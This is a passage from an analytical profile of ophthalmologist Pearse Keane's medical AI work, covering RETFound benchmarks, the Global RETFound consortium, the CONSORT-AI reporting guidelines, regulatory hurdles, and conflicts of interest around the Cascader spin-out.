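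On a separate glaucoma dataset, RETFound ranked the eyes about as well as the vote did. But at the threshold fixed in advance, it flagged almost 99% of the eyes with glaucoma and about 92% of the healthy ones. A hospital could probably avoid many of these false positives by resetting the threshold on its own patients, but it would need labelled cases. The researchers fine-tuned RETFound only once, with its default settings, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

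RETFound now also competes with models that handle both images and text. In *VOLMO*, Qin, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on material from ophthalmology journals and on labelled eye images. They compared it with 12 copies of RETFound, each tuned to detect one condition or sign. VOLMO's average F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, was 87.4%, compared with 80.9% for RETFound. VOLMO scored higher on nine of the 12 conditions and signs according to the paper's results table, but on eight according to its text.

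One of the widest gaps was for drusen, the small yellow deposits of early AMD, where VOLMO scored 84.5% and RETFound 69.0%. Image resolution may partly explain this. Drusen can be only a few pixels wide, and RETFound normally works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while VOLMO divides each image into larger, more detailed tiles. The ranking was less clear in UK Biobank, where VOLMO was better at detecting AMD and RETFound slightly better at detecting diabetic retinopathy.

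VOLMO is a specialised model, and it easily beat MedGemma-27B, a general medical model more than ten times its size, which averaged 61.8%. So specialised training is still useful, especially for fine distinctions such as the grades of diabetic retinopathy. It seems to work best on top of a strong general model, as in RETFound-DINOv2. There is now little reason to use the original RETFound, except as a free and familiar standard of comparison.

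### Global RETFound

Keane's group and its partners have responded by seeking much more varied data. In September 2025 they launched Global RETFound, a consortium of more than 100 research groups, according to NUS Medicine's *NUS Co-leads Push to Build First Global Medical AI Foundation Model* (2025). Moorfields and UCL lead it with the National University of Singapore and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. *Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model* (Tham, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to train the consortium's model on more than 100 million colour fundus photographs, over 100 times as many as the original fundus model had.

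Many hospitals cannot legally send patients' images abroad, so the consortium offers two ways to take part. A hospital with suitable computers can train an image-generating model on its own photographs and send only the model's parameters to the coordinating centre, which uses the model to produce synthetic photographs resembling the hospital's own. A hospital without the computers or expertise can instead send real photographs, with identifying details removed, to a secure cloud system. The final training set will mix real and synthetic images.

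The first method keeps the photographs inside the hospital, but it does not remove every privacy risk. In the 2017 DeepMind protocol, the researchers said they knew of no way to recreate patients' images from the algorithms. But image generators are designed to produce images that resemble their training data, and researchers have shown that some can reproduce pictures from it. Synthetic images may also leave out rare diseases if the generator was trained on too few examples of them.

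The consortium plans to test the model on real photographs kept out of training and to release it free for non-commercial research. Its 2025 paper describes the plan and contains no results. If the plan works, the model should improve most clearly on the original RETFound with photographs from cameras and populations that were not in the original's training data, such as the Brazilian set on which the original did little better than chance.

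## Testing and deploying medical AI, with Alastair Denniston and Eric Topol

The 2018 DeepMind study was retrospective, so it did not show whether the system would help patients in a clinic. Keane has worked with Alastair Denniston and Eric Topol on how to test medical AI and prepare doctors to use it.

Denniston is a consultant ophthalmologist and Professor of Regulatory Science and Innovation at the University of Birmingham. According to the biography published with his *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, he also chairs the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, set up the commission to advise the government.

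Topol is a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California and editor-in-chief of the medical news site Medscape. In an essay on the future of medicine, Topol (2026) argues that AI can make diagnosis more accurate, help prevent disease and make the relationship between doctors and patients more humane. Keane has been a guest on Medicine and the Machine, the podcast Topol hosts with the physician and writer Abraham Verghese.

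*A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023), which Denniston and Topol co-authored, introduced RETFound. When Keane won the Gabor Medal in 2025, he thanked "three inspirational champions of my work": Topol, Denniston and Sir Peng Khaw, a glaucoma surgeon at Moorfields (Association of Optometrists, *Professor Pearse Keane receives Royal Society accolade*, 2025). Khaw is also listed on the RETFound paper, but as a member of a large consortium.

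### The 2019 review

Keane, Denniston and Topol co-wrote a 2019 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that compared how well deep learning and health professionals detect disease in medical images. Xiaoxuan Liu and Livia Faes were its first authors. By early 2024 the review was Keane's second most cited paper, after the 2018 DeepMind study, according to Exaly's *Pearse A Keane publication by citations* (2024).

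The team's search found 31,587 articles, and 82 studies met its criteria. Only 25 of these tested their programs on data from outside the source used to build them. A fair comparison with professionals requires this because a program can do well on familiar data by picking up the quirks of one hospital. It also requires the professionals to judge the same cases as the program, since otherwise one side may get easier ones. Only 14 studies met both conditions.

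In those 14 studies, deep learning found 87.0% of the disease cases and the professionals found 86.4%. Deep learning correctly cleared 92.5% of the people without the disease, compared with 90.5% for the professionals. These differences are well within the margin of error. The team also used the most accurate result from each study and combined many diseases and types of scan, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product. The review did find that five out of six of the studies it included could not support a comparison between deep learning and professionals.

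### Reporting rules for trials

The review also found that many researchers described their work too poorly for others to judge it, and its findings helped Liu, Denniston and others to write new guidelines for trial reports and protocols. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. SPIRIT is the equivalent for protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial starts. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended CONSORT to AI, and a companion paper extended SPIRIT. Keane belonged to the group behind both, but he credited Liu with leading the work when The Ophthalmologist asked him in 2022 whom he looked up to.

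The team had few trials to learn from, as only seven of the 316 AI trials listed in the US trials registry in May 2019 had published results. They drafted 29 possible items and invited doctors, statisticians, regulators, patients and journal editors to rate them. In the first round, 103 people did so, and 31 of them met for two days in January 2020 to discuss and vote on the items. An item needed 80% of the vote to be included, and CONSORT-AI ended up with 14.

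One item requires researchers to state which version of the algorithm they tested. Companies update software often, and without this rule they could use a trial of an old version to sell a new one. Another item requires researchers to explain how they handled poor or missing data. If they drop blurred scans without saying so, the program will look better in the trial than it does in a clinic, where some patients cannot keep still. Only 77% voted for this item at first, but 97% did after the group reworded it.

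A third item requires researchers to describe any analysis of the program's errors or justify not having done one. A program can perform well on average but consistently fail on one kind of patient, and it would repeat that failure in every hospital that used it.

The CONSORT-AI checklist can make a weak trial easier to recognise but cannot strengthen it. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after the checklist. The median trial report covered 90% of the items, but only ten reports mentioned CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Most researchers would report some of the items anyway, such as the trial's use of AI. They often left out other details, including the algorithm's version, and without it readers cannot be sure which program the results apply to.

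Denniston and Liu also lead STANDING Together, a project to make sure AI works well for people of different sexes and ethnicities. Denniston's commission has since turned to what happens after a product reaches hospitals. It published its final report on 10 September 2026, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) from HSSIB, England's health safety investigators. Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* lists the commission's recommendations, which include monitoring products throughout their use and giving the public access to safety information. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, adds that patients want to know when AI is part of their care. The government had yet to respond formally when the report came out.

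### Commentaries with Topol

Keane and Topol have written at least three short commentaries together. The first, *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, appeared on 28 August 2018. The same journal published the trial of IDx-DR that day, as Medscape's *AI Speeds Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis Without Specialist* shows. IDx-DR examines photographs for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor reading them. Its makers had tested it on 900 patients at ten sites, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised it that April, according to AMA's *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*. The commentary's keywords, preventive medicine and randomised controlled trials, suggest it argues that a program that diagnoses by itself could catch disease early, but that doctors should ask for the kind of trial evidence they expect of a drug.

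Keane and DeepMind had published their own system two weeks earlier. It analyzed a more complicated kind of image and covered many more diseases than IDx-DR, but only IDx-DR had been tested in a prospective trial, in which researchers recruit patients first and then run the program. IDx-DR was also already on the market.

The second commentary, published in *The Lancet* in 2019, argued for reinventing the eye examination. Keane had been pursuing this idea since his work on binocular OCT, which Moorfields Eye Hospital hoped patients might one day use at home or at a GP's surgery, pharmacy or optician's. With AI to read the scans, a person could have a thorough examination without seeing a specialist. His tests of the prototype show that this was still a long way off.

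In the third, published in *The Lancet* in 2021, Keane and Topol called for doctors to learn about deep learning. In a summary reproduced in Links Medicus' *AI-facilitated health care requires education of clinicians* (2021), Topol said that such teaching was needed and that the time was right for it.

Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) later proposed three levels of training in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?* All clinicians would get a few hours on the basics, so that they can answer patients' questions and make sense of records from clinics that use AI. Most would also learn to use particular products and recognise their typical errors. A few would become "clinical champions", who choose products and plan how to use them safely, starting at least two years before a service opens.

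Misra and his co-authors consider the lack of trained staff a key reason AI is still scarce in the NHS. That may be true of products hospitals can already buy, but it cannot explain what happened to the 2018 system, because there was no product for staff to learn to use.

### From research code to medical device

Keane told a conference of optometrists in February 2024 that ophthalmology was the NHS's busiest specialty, with about 10 million appointments a year, and that some people went blind because of delays. The 2018 system was supposed to help by bringing a retina specialist's expertise into the community. But he said that six years after the "hype", it was "not in real-world use" (AOP's *Professor Pearse Keane on the transformative power of AI*, 2024). He told Jones much the same in February 2025.

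How the project began may partly explain this. In a lecture at Brunel University, *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, Keane (2018) listed the questions he had faced in July 2015: whether the data were good and plentiful enough, whether the idea was technically feasible, and what ethics and governance required. These were the right questions for starting a research project, and answering them led to a research agreement, but the list did not include who would turn the program into a product.

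In the 2025 interview, he described the work that remains after a paper appears. Researchers have experimental code and a dataset on which it performed well. Before doctors can use the program to treat patients, it has to become a medical device, and programmers must rewrite the code to make every line reliable and documented. The makers also need clinical evidence from studies in different regions. They then apply to the FDA in the United States or for a CE mark in Europe, which takes years, thousands of pages of paperwork and a lot of money.

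Keane explained that if a company says its software can read scans from any OCT machine, regulators will want evidence for every type. That demand is reasonable, given how badly the 2018 system did on an unfamiliar scanner before retraining. A manufacturer that takes on the software will probably adapt it to its own machines first.

Someone then has to sell the product, support its users and take legal responsibility for it. Keane pointed out that an NHS hospital exists to care for patients and is badly placed to help a customer in Sheffield with software. It also cannot take on the risk that someone in Brazil goes blind and sues. A hospital can license its program to an established company or start a new company.

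The last problem is who pays for the software. A company could charge for each use, sell subscriptions or give the software away, but Keane expected the NHS to pay only if there was strong evidence that it improved health or lowered costs. This can leave a new product stuck, because its makers need money and clinics to gather that evidence but can't get the money without it. The standard is also higher in the UK than in some countries. Keane told the optometrists that Google's program for diabetic retinopathy had screened more than 200,000 people in India and Thailand, but that in the UK a program would have to improve on a good screening service run by people.

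Jones's article describes about 500 medical AI systems as "making their way through" FDA approval. Keane probably meant systems that had already been cleared, since the report of his 2024 talk puts that number at more than 500. Grzybowski and Jin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union*, found that even for products with a CE mark, there was limited evidence on how they fit into clinics' work and how they are monitored afterwards.

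### Cascader

Moorfields, the UCL Institute of Ophthalmology and Topcon Healthcare, which makes eye scanners, launched a company called Cascader in May 2025. Keane is a co-founder and its chief medical adviser. Peter Thomas, a Moorfields consultant and the hospital's chief clinical information officer, became chief executive, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *New company launched to advance AI-driven eyecare* (2025). The hospital said that the algorithms were then used only for research and that revenue from the partnership would benefit the NHS.

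Cascader is starting with diseases of the macula such as AMD, according to *AI eye imaging innovation could improve disease diagnosis* (2025), an announcement from UCLB, UCL's commercialisation company. It later hopes to offer tools for high-street opticians and hospital clinics, and to detect disease elsewhere in the body. Topcon can supply what Keane said a hospital lacks, including technical support and customers around the world. But its involvement gives Cascader a reason to make the software work on Topcon's scanners first.

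Keane told The Ophthalmologist for its 2026 Power List that his team had refined and validated the DeepMind algorithm and brought it "a step closer to patients", but he did not claim that patients were benefiting from it yet. Cascader had apparently not announced regulatory clearance for any product by late 2026. In August 2025 it had applied to register its name as a trade mark for goods including medical AI software (Intellectual Property Office, *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/034*, 2025), but a trade mark gives no permission to sell a medical device. By comparison, IDx was founded in 2010 and received authorisation in 2018.

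Keane helped to found Cascader, a company that sells, or hopes to sell, the kind of AI his research group evaluates. He also directs INSIGHT, which provides Cascader with curated data and computing. This arrangement could benefit patients, since the people who know the algorithm best are working to get it into clinics, but it also gives Keane a commercial interest in favourable results.

The main safeguard is disclosure. In the 2018 lecture, Keane declared consultancy for DeepMind and speaker fees from seven companies, including Topcon. In the 2024 article with Misra and colleagues, he declared ties to 14 companies. His ties to Topcon alone covered board membership, consultancy, speaking fees and travel, and he held shares in another company. That list predates Cascader, which his later papers should add.

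Researchers who get approval to use INSIGHT see only anonymised data, but at Cascader's launch neither Moorfields nor UCLB said who decides on the company's requests, whether Keane takes part, or whether he owns shares in it. Readers can be more careful when interests are disclosed, but independent tests protect them better. Because Keane's group had released RETFound, other groups could test it, and they sometimes found shortcomings. They will be able to test Cascader's products only if the company lets them. CONSORT-AI would at least require anyone reporting a trial of these products to state whether others can access them.

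### The camera in Western Australia

In October 2024 the Lions Eye Institute announced that its outreach service, Lions Outback Vision, had won AU$5 million from the Western Australian government. The money was for a mobile retinal camera with built-in AI to screen people in the remote Pilbara region for diabetic retinopathy and other eye diseases. Jones presents this as a practical use of an algorithm from Keane's UCL group but does not name it. The algorithm is unlikely to be the 2018 system, which reads OCT scans, not the photographs usually used in this kind of screening. A version of RETFound adapted to diabetic retinopathy would fit better, but the connection with Keane's group is unconfirmed.

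Jones wrote about the camera before it was in use and gave no results. The project would be a demanding test because many of the patients would be Indigenous Australians. Keane warned in the same interview that a tool developed for white Irish people might not work well for these patients.

### His views on AI

In that February 2025 interview, Keane said that AI is not magic but a set of advanced statistical models that are good at tasks such as classifying images. He also said that it had no initiative and, for the foreseeable future, would spot only the patterns people had taught it to recognise. The claim about patterns was already hard to reconcile with RETFound, which learns from images without labels, and with his own expectation that a model trained on 10 million images would show abilities nobody had planned. The remark about initiative is now out of date for general AI systems, which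 carry out long tasks with little supervision, but it remains true of a program that only grades diabetic retinopathy.

He also stressed that medical AI models are "locked" after training and do not keep learning while in use. In 2024, Misra and colleagues had called the opposite belief a common misconception. The CONSORT-AI group left out systems that keep learning because it knew of no real examples in healthcare. A locked model can still start making more mistakes if a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients, and the hospital will notice only if someone is checking.

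Keane described AI systems as "quite brittle" when they move between devices. His group has made some progress on this. Moorfields BRC's *ARVO* (2026), a report from that year's eye research conference, describes a tool by Justin Engelmann that marks and measures the layers of the retina on OCT scans from different machines. The tool addresses only part of the problem, because diagnosing disease takes more than measuring layers. Keane also spoke at the conference about starting a company and turning research code into a certified device.

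His interest in language models has grown quickly. In 2024 he told The Ophthalmologist that he was excited about models trained on both text and eye images, which could answer questions about a scan. A year later he bet that ChatGPT would suggest good possible diagnoses for a patient with sudden loss of vision, though he strongly advised against using it that way. He preferred that patients use such models to put a doctor's letter into plain language. By 2026 Ariel Ong, in his group, had developed a way to extract information from doctors' letters for research with language models.

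Keane told the optometrists in 2024 that AI's most important use would be in planning clinical trials and finding patients for them, not in direct care. A program that searches records for suitable patients does not necessarily need regulatory approval, so hospitals could benefit from it sooner. He has nevertheless put much of his effort since then into Cascader, which has to go through the slower process of getting approval.

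In 2025 he was less certain whether one model could serve the whole world. He said a global model was the ideal, but an Irish or New Zealand model might work better, or even separate ones for Dublin and Auckland. The work his group presented in 2026 supports both possibilities. Yukun Zhou found that programs trained in one country to estimate age from the retina can lose accuracy in other populations. Yilan Wu presented RETFound Plus, which learns from changes in the retina over time and was more accurate across several ethnic groups. Keane said that year that his team was already evaluating Global RETFound on diseases of the eye and the rest of the body. To settle the question, the team would have to compare it with models trained for a single country, using patients from that country.
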